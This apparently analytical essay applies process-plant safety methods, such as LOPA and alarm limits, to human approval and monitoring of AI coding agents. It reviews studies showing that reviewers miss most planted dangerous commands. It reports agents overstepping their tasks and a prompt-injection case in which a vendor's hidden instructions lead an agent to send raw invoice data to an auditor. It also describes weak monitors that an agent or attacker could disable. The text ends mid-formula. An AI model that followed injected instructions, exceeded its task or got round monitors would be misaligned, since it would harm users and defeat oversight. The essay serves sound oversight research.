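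The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, ranks safeguards by how little they need in order to work. The July 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* puts passive safeguards first, such as a concrete radiation shield, followed by automatic systems, equipment that a person has to switch on, and finally administrative measures such as written procedures. Plants can combine all four. ONR expected to publish the final version in December, according to NIA's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

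### How many alarms one person can answer

*Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a message that a pump has started normally is not an alarm and only distracts the operator from real ones.

EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, limits how many alarms a plant should give its operators. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, operators should get an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, which draws on this guide and the American standard ISA-18.2, describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than an operator can effectively manage, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example.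 The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

One alarm every ten minutes comes to 72 in a 12-hour shift. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators were expected to handle at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, and where investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to the official report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, 275 alarms went off in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every two and a half seconds, or about 25 times the rate that counts as an alarm flood.

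The alarms were only part of the problem. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, an operator might still have believed the false valve reading, but would have had more time to question it.

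Limits on the number of alarms depend on how many a person can handle, so each alarm a plant adds uses up part of a fixed allowance. Permission modes in coding agents classify one tool call at a time, and the number of questions a user receives depends on how busy the agent is.

### What an operator's response is worth

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a method for estimating how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards against it. The analyst estimates how often the initial failure occurs, then gives each safeguard a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is 1/PFD. A safeguard that fails one time in ten has a PFD of 0.1 and a risk reduction factor of 10. If the safeguards are independent,

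*f*<sub>harm</sub> = *f*<sub>start</sub> × PFD<sub>1</sub> × PFD<sub>2</sub> × … × PFD<sub>*n*</sub>

where *f*<sub>start</sub> is the yearly rate of the initial failure and *f*<sub>harm</sub> is the yearly rate of the accident. If *f*<sub>harm</sub> is above the company's target, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one. The method gives only the order of magnitude.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the usual formula for the probability that equipment fails on demand, PFD = λ*T*/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and *T* is the time between tests. Suppose a shutdown valve fails unnoticed about once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 a year, and the plant tests it annually. A failure then stays hidden for half a year on average, and the PFD is 0.01.

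For an operator, the analyst uses a human error probability instead. No annual test shows that an operator is still as reliable as first estimated, which Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, lists among the method's difficulties. HSE puts the typical failure rate for operator action at one in ten demands, and the best at one in a hundred.

Plants usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats a claim up to that factor as a low-integrity safety function. A company that claims more must treat the alarm, the operator and the connected equipment as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic shutdowns, and meet a more demanding standard. Even a factor of ten needs to be justified, and *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*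 presents a tool for checking it against the time the operator needs to decide and act, and the conditions they work in. According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs Updated 2011*, some companies give people no credit at all, partly because a site's human error rate is hard to measure.

Chambers lists three conditions for crediting a protection layer. The layer must be independent of the initial failure and of the other layers, it must be able to prevent the accident alone, and the company must have documents to prove both. To meet the second condition, an operator must "detect – think – do". Chambers finds that companies often credit an operator after considering only whether the operator would detect the hazard.

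HSE gives no credit for an operator's response if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, if the response uses equipment that belongs to another protection layer, or if the operator has other demands on their time. The last condition would rule out most people who supervise an agent while doing other work.

### Three layers and a sticky residue

Suppose the vessel's cooling control fails once in ten years. A company could not claim a much lower rate, because the process industry's standard does not allow it to claim less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or roughly one in 11 years, for an ordinary control system.

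| Layer | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Explosions per year with this layer and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.1 |
| Operator responds to the alarm | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The three layers together reduce the rate by a factor of 100,000, to one explosion in a million years. For comparison, ONR's framework sets the upper limit of broadly acceptable risk to an individual at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

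Now suppose that the chemicals sometimes leave a sticky residue. It coats the temperature sensor that both the alarm and the automatic shutdown use, so the reading stays normal, and it also clogs the inlet of the relief valve. Let *c* be the probability that the residue has disabled all three layers when the cooling fails, and let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> be their probabilities of failing for separate reasons, with the values in the table. The probability that all three fail is then

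*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub>

If *c* is only 0.001, this comes to 0.00101 instead of 0.00001. The vessel would then explode about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times the rate in the table. A relief valve ten times as reliable would make almost no difference, because the residue would still clog it. ONR likewise says that shared causes limit the reliability of backup equipment in general, however many copies there are. The plant would do better to remove the residue, or to have the shutdown respond to something other than temperature.

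Something like this happened in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. Among other failures, the tank's level gauge had stuck. The operators were watching that gauge, and the high-level alarms didn't sound because they used the same reading. HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that more than 40 people were injured and the fire burned for several days. According to Chambers, tank filling had relied on operators both to control the process and to catch errors. After the accident, it also had an electromechanical system as the final layer of protection.

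People can share causes of failure too. A second operator who sees the same screens may add as little protection as a second pilot who confirms an entry, and ONR expects analysts to allow for this. The initial failure can also make the operator less reliable. At Milford Haven, the disturbance that required a quick response also produced the flood of alarms. An error rate of one in ten from ordinary shifts would have been far too low for those 11 minutes.

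King (2015) warns in *LOPA* that the method's simplicity can give a false sense of security. The multiplication is easy and the result looks precise, but it depends on the protection layers being independent, which can't be checked from the formula.

### The first thirty minutes

Under British guidance, a nuclear plant's safety should not depend on operators doing anything in roughly the first 30 minutes after a safety system is needed. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that automatic systems must handle faster faults alone and have enough capacity to last. For example, a tank of emergency cooling water must hold enough for half an hour without anyone starting another supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing operators at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

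ONR describes the 30-minute rule as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The figure doesn't come from timing operators, so the dispute over how well nuclear crews perform in simulators doesn't settle whether the rule is right. The rule's main purpose is to make designers build adequate automatic protection.

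The clock starts when the plant indicates to the operator that a safety system is needed. The Western European regulators' association starts it at the fault itself, which is less generous to the operator if the fault stays hidden for ten minutes. In ONR's version, the plant can count on an operator's action only if

max(30, *t*<sub>ready</sub>) + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>limit</sub>

where *t*<sub>ready</sub> is the time operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, *t*<sub>act</sub> is the time the action takes, and *t*<sub>limit</sub> is the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still work. All three are in minutes.

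Suppose operators need 12 minutes to get ready and 10 to act, and the limit is 35. They would probably finish in 22 minutes. But the rule counts 30 minutes for getting ready instead of 12, which brings the total to 40, so the designer can't rely on the operators and has to automate the action or find a way to extend the limit. Existing plants can ask for exceptions but have to explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable.

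Operators can start a safety system before it starts automatically, and can step in if it doesn't work properly, but they should not be able to switch it off while it is responding correctly to a fault. An unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money, whereas cancelling a necessary one can destroy the plant. Coding agents usually lack this restriction, and a user who can press Escape to stop a run can often also choose a mode that skips the checks.

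ONR accepts that 30 minutes can be too cautious when a worker outside the control room is already involved in the task, the signal is clear and the response is simple. Its example is a crane driver, who controls the load, faces only a few obvious faults and always responds by stopping the crane.

Someone who sees a coding agent start to delete the wrong folder is in a similar position, provided that pressing Escape stops the agent in time. But a user who comes back from lunch to find half the customer records moved to a new database is more like an operator in a control room, and has to work out what happened before doing anything. A system that depends on this user should keep the records usable while the user works this out.

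### Separate shutdown systems and permits to work

If the same computer controlled the cooling and the shutdown, a single software fault could overheat the vessel and disable its protection. ONR's principles therefore advise against connecting a safety system to outside systems. If a connection is unavoidable, the plant has to show that faults can't spread across it, particularly from less important equipment. Nobody should be able to change the safety system's logic or data except through secure maintenance procedures.

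A design error in a program will be in every copy of it, so two copies are not two independent layers. If a plant can't show that one software system is reliable enough, ONR suggests adding a different one, such as one that uses another technology.

A safety system that operators can't cancel also has to activate at the right times. MCAS activated when it shouldn't have because it relied on a single sensor. For the most important safety functions, ONR wants a system that still works after any single random failure and preferably detects faults by measuring different quantities.

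Some safeguards for agents may not meet these principles. Meta's Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, the agent it checks, so a fault in that machine, or an attacker who took it over, might disable both. A monitor that reads only the agent's summary of its work has the same weakness as the alarm that shared a sensor with the shutdown system. A sandbox is closer to a proper shutdown system, as long as the agent can't edit the sandbox's settings.

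Workers often have to disable safeguards to do maintenance, so it needs another form of control, the permit to work. This is a written authorisation for one hazardous job. It normally lists the equipment, the work, the hazards, the precautions (such as closing off a pipe) and how long the permit is valid. The person responsible for the plant signs it before the job starts, and the workers hand it back when they finish.

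Other workers also rely on permits to know what state the plant is in. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, maintenance workers had removed a pump's relief valve and not yet replaced it. The public inquiry concluded that the night shift had started the pump without knowing this. Paperwork for the missing valve existed but had not reached them. Gas escaped and caught fire, and 167 people died.

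Having guidance also doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. In 2011, an explosion killed four workers emptying a tank at a refinery in Pembrokeshire, as IMCA's *UK HSE prosecution following 2011 fatal explosion in oil refinery* (2019) reports. HSE's *Explosion and Fire* notes that the industry already knew the risks of tank cleaning and had well-established ways to control them, including guidance on permits.

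A permit is much narrower than most standing permissions. If a user tells a scaffold to always allow a command, the permission may still apply next month, in circumstances the user never considered. An agent that needs to change a production database could instead get credentials that work only on that database and expire after an hour. The next person or agent to use the database would also need to know what the first agent had left unfinished.

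### Agents have no list of hazards

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with a list of things that can go wrong. Engineers can write a reasonably good list for a chemical plant because it contains known substances in known quantities, and the same model of valve may have years of failure records from similar sites. The list is never complete. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) says that designers of a nuclear plant can't predict every condition it will meet. But the list doesn't have to cover the kinds of actions an AI agent can take, because a vessel can't send an email or write a program that opens its own valves.

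An agent with a command shell can do both, and nobody can list all the sequences of actions it might take. Its failure rates are also hard to estimate. ONR wants claims about a component's reliability to take into account how new the component is and whether past experience with it comes from a similar setting. By this standard, a developer who replaces the model has to gather much of the evidence again. Adelard, a consultancy that has studied AI for ONR, says it is hard to show that AI systems are safe partly because their behaviour is learned from data, is difficult to explain and changes over time.

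The multiplication rule has a further problem with agents, because a PFD is an average over events that arise by chance, such as a pressure rise in a vessel, and agents can also face deliberate attacks. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can keep rewriting them until one version gets past every layer, then reuse it. A filter that stops 99 of 100 ordinary mistakes could stop far fewer of these attacks.

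However, designers can often list the outcomes that matter. The invoice agent could combine its tools in countless ways, but money can leave the firm's account in only a few, and the bank controls all of them. Like a relief valve that caps pressure, a daily limit at the bank caps the loss even if the agent has misread every invoice and the bookkeeper has stopped paying attention. Individual payments can still be wrong.

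The bookkeeper is still useful as another layer of protection. Before counting someone in this job as a safeguard, a plant would have to show that they saw the original invoice, had time to check it and could stop the payment. Even then, it would normally claim that they reduce the risk by no more than a factor of ten. An agent's developer has no obvious reason to assume more without measuring how many bad actions people stop.

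## Do people who approve agent actions catch the dangerous ones?

The European Union's AI Act includes a similar safeguard, requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. These could include an agent that rejects applicants, but usually not one that repairs code. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

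According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies and regulators still need a way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the challenge of defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own bias.

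Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks and autonomy, so it does not require anyone to approve every action. An overseer could instead watch the system and stop it if necessary. Either way, the overseer has to notice a bad action, and awareness of automation bias helps only if it changes what the overseer does. Several recent studies, mostly of programmers, provide evidence on this.

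### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the change with an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same dangerous commands to auto mode's classifier.

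Anthropic reports five of the numbers below, and the other four follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Process plants rate a safeguard by its risk reduction factor, which here is the number of dangerous commands divided by the number missed. That factor was about 1.2 for the testers (1,053/910) and about 9 for the classifier (1,053/116). A plant might credit an operator with a factor of ten, far higher than the testers' factor.

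Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, for a combined factor of about 9.6. If the two had failed independently, the combined factor would have been about 10.5. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, probably because some of the commands it missed also looked harmless to the testers.

A second person would not have solved the problem either. Two testers who judged independently would together catch about 25% of the commands (1 − 0.864²), and the real figure may well be lower because people who read the same prompt can miss the same things. Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. People may do better at that task than at approving commands, but their agreement is worth little if both simply trust the system.

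The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the drop. The rest looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts.

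Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was defending a change to its own product that also lets Claude work longer without stopping. The experiment also has no figure for how often the classifier blocked safe commands, and a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. This affects the testers' score less, but they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Programmers in their own projects know which files matter and would suffer if those files disappeared, but they may also be more tired or more eager to finish.

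Manual approval would be a weak safeguard against such commands even if people caught four times as many in their own projects. They would still miss nearly half, giving a risk reduction factor of about 2.2. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense for an engineer who knows the system and carefully reviews a few commands, but much less sense for someone who has already answered fifty approval prompts in the same session.

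### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 39% shows that users read and object to some of what Claude proposes, but it doesn't measure how often they catch danger, because a user can also reject a plan that is clumsy or misses the point. Plans come up less often than tool calls and describe the work in ordinary language, whereas permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often about commands that are hard to read.

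The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and approved the rest. Ordinary users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. These are different groups of people, but the gap suggests that the testers were reading the prompts at least some of the time.

Fatigue, which can lead users to turn approval prompts off, is a separate problem from unreadable prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned the prompts off, so the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both. Reducing fatigue would not fix unreadable prompts, because even a well-rested user cannot see what is inside a script when the prompt gives only its name.

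By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a scaffold should not treat them as a stable preference.

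Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to fix this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. These developers may think of the code as the thing to check, but a command can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in it.

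Wu and colleagues also asked whether developers knew of security or privacy incidents, or worrying practices, involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that knowledge makes people careless. Still, it casts doubt on any rule that relies heavily on people's awareness of automation bias.

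Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. These developers may simply be more careful, or the diff may give them something concrete to compare with the agent's request.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

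These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People doing riskier work might have kept manual approval for that reason, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show the rate of harm across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of serious harm per session, despite its lower percentage.

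So the 6.3% and 2.4% figures are much weaker evidence about whether auto mode prevents harm than the experiment is. Some serious harm also got through manual approval when people worked on their own projects, which answers the possible objection that people are far more vigilant there than in the experiment. The figures can't be used to tell how much harm the users stopped.

### What experienced users do

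People who stop reading approval prompts may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

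Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than nine turns in ten run uninterrupted. Part of the rise may have causes other than vigilance. New users who refuse a command at a prompt don't need to interrupt, and experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

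The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though such commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings. The interruptions are good evidence that people watch whether the work is going well, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a harmful command in time.

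Based on this study, Anthropic advises policymakers not to require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It suggests they ask instead whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. This advice suits Anthropic, which sells an agent that is more useful with fewer interruptions, but the later experiment supports the case against requiring approval for every action. The case for monitoring needs a similar test, because no experiment of that size (1,053 people) has yet measured whether people monitoring a run with a stop button catch planted dangerous commands.

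### Where people catch more

Some independent experiments have found much higher detection rates than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

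This corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 2.5. The conditions were favourable because the prompts described each action and its cost in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the day had only 18 prompts. Whether some actions counted as overreach was a matter of taste. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. No real money or messages were involved.

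A second group in Yan's experiment saw only the actions that a model had flagged for review. The model flagged all seven overreach actions and cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but participants blocked 54% of the overreach, no more than people who saw every prompt. With so few prompts, fatigue was probably not the main problem for either group. The result suggests that people won't necessarily catch nearly everything just because they see fewer prompts.

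The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan cannot establish why, partly because the two groups did not see the same prompts. People who have already chosen the cautious option may feel less need to be cautious again. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

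*Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds on people who either browsed alone or supervised an agent that browsed for them. The supervisors could stop the agent or take over at any time. They avoided ten of the patterns more often than people browsing alone did, four equally often and two less often. For example, they avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people browsing alone.

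However, the supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulations. They often avoided one without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the pressure tactics around the others. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Each of these rates comes from only about ten people, so the comparison for any single pattern is shaky. Still, stopping when the agent does something unexpected seems useful for people who can't inspect everything, provided that the agent's mistake looks unexpected.

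In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers had more time to review an agent's code. Each of the 36 participants completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. They fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects.

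| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in finished code | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software, approving every action | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 60% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that people outside software make better reviewers. The pattern does fit laboratory studies of complacency, in which people missed failures when they had other things to do. Yan's participants only had to approve or refuse, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish code and the prompts interrupted them. No experiment has yet separately varied the number of prompts, their wording and how often the actions are dangerous, so how much each matters is still unknown.

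### Measuring a reviewer

Reviewers can't reliably tell a firm whether they catch dangerous actions. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Experience with agents made no difference to detection, but skill in Python did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Heart rate didn't distinguish those who caught a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements gave no reliable sign either.

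The time programmers spent was more revealing. They took 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, and may have been reading and thinking then. An approval log could provide similar evidence if it recorded how long each prompt stayed open. Someone who answers after half a second cannot have read a long command, though a prompt that stays open for ten minutes may only mean that the person was away.

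*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such logs to test a bank's claims about how autonomous its agents are. If a bank claimed, for example, that a person approves every material action, the claim would fail if the logs showed that people were approving actions reflexively. This is a good test where the logs exist, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

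A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be careless or may have a very good agent, and logs alone can't show which. A harmless planted test can, and Anthropic's experiment is a model for one. The scaffold holds back a real request and displays a dangerous one in its place. Nothing runs, whether the reviewer approves or refuses. The reviewer then learns that it was a test and sees the real request. The record should include how many prompts came before the test, since a reviewer's performance in the first ten minutes may not predict performance in the fourth hour. It should also include how often the reviewer refuses safe requests, because someone who refuses everything would pass every test.

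To support a risk reduction factor of ten, a reviewer must miss no more than one dangerous request in ten. The probability that someone who misses exactly that many passes *n* tests in a row is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. So 29 straight passes would be reasonable evidence for a factor of ten. With one test per hundred prompts, that takes 2,900 prompts. A team could pool its results to get there sooner, but would then know only how well the team does on average. Far fewer tests are needed to show that a reviewer falls short. A reviewer who deserves a factor of ten would fail two tests in a row only 1% of the time, so failing the first two tests is already a strong reason not to rely on that person.

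Tests may also improve attention. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. The study had no group without this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The effect of seeing the agent fail once may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Because there were so few participants and the tasks differed somewhat, this is only weak evidence that a yearly test would do little to keep people alert.

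If regular tests keep people alert, the results hold only while the tests continue. Bainbridge objected that planted failures would make operators stop trusting the computer, but telling the reviewer immediately that a request was a test should reduce that risk. A reviewer who refuses a real destructive command may also assume it was another test and never ask why the agent tried to run it. The scaffold can prevent this by labelling every test afterwards, so that the reviewer notices when a refused command has no label.

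The difficulty of the tests also matters. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, and most testers still missed them. But a reviewer who learns to spot a command that wipes a disk may still approve `npm test` after the agent has changed the script it runs. For the invoice firm, a fair test would be a forged bill from a regular supplier with one digit of the bank account number changed, set up so that no money is sent if the bookkeeper approves it.

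## At which step should a person have to approve?

The bookkeeper would see that forged bill at the last possible moment, when the agent asks to send the money. The firm could also require approval earlier, when it sets the task or when the agent proposes a plan. The bookkeeper would see different information at each step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of approval step with an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and reports to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would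 give the auditor the raw invoice data that the user ruled out.

### Five places to ask

| What the person approves | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still undo | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The task and its limits, in the user's own words | Everything, since nothing has happened | Whatever the user didn't foresee, such as the vendor's note |
| The plan | The intended steps, in ordinary language | Nearly everything, if the agent has only read files so far | Departures from the plan, and steps too vague to judge |
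| Each action | One command or message, usually without its history | This action, but not the earlier ones | Harmless-looking steps that add up, and commands that do more than they seem to |
| The finished output | The whole result | Whatever has stayed in the agent's workspace | Plausible errors, and side effects that left no trace in the result |
| The release | The recipient and, if the reviewer opens it, the content | Everything that hasn't already left | A bad attachment with an innocent name, and earlier leaks by another route |

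Approving the goal takes little extra effort because the user is already thinking about the task. Limits set at this point need no further attention later, provided they are final. In Yan's experiment, the group that set rules in advance wrote 16 "never" rules, which stopped 31 unrequested actions without another question. Their "ask" rules left the decision for later, and participants then approved most of the unrequested actions these rules covered. The rules didn't clearly save time. Including setup, this group spent 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 for people who approved every action, a difference that could be due to chance.

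Choosing "ask" was reasonable, though. A rule against spending money would have blocked the airport lounge pass, but it would also have blocked the airport ride the user had requested. Ten of the 16 "never" rules concerned private information, the only category in which the task didn't require any action.

The plan for the auditor's report would probably be to total the invoices, write a report and email it. A reviewer would have no reason to object, because the agent goes wrong only after it reads the vendor's note. Plan review is better at catching a misunderstanding that is there from the start, such as a plan to reconcile the wrong year.

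A person will see the raw rows in report.csv if they open the finished file, but probably won't if they see only a request to send it. So it makes sense to show the content and the recipient together, just before release. But this check would miss the leak if the agent had already uploaded the rows to a website to convert them into another format. Only an earlier approval gate, or a limit on which sites the agent can reach, would have stopped that.

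Late approval suits coding agents because their edits can stay in a sandbox until a programmer reads the finished change. A mistake before that point mostly wastes time. An agent that answers customers leaves no time for such a review, because customers receive each message as soon as the agent sends it.

### What a useful prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and had them decide on 12 requests, half of them dangerous.

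| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| These details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

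For the auditor's report, the consequence screen showed the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the reviewer could open the steps that proved this. The screen didn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from simply showing reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for dangerous requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests. The volunteers saw far more dangerous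 requests than most reviewers do, which probably kept them alert.

The consequence screen depends on a program that records which files the agent made from which others. If that record is wrong, the screen could give a reviewer false confidence, and nobody has tested whether reviewers would notice. The program can also block actions without asking anyone. In separate tests with two small models, blocking cut the number of attacked runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each model also finished four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The program recognised 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, but 51 when parts of it were missing.

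### When is a question worth its cost?

A question is worth asking if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs to ask:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

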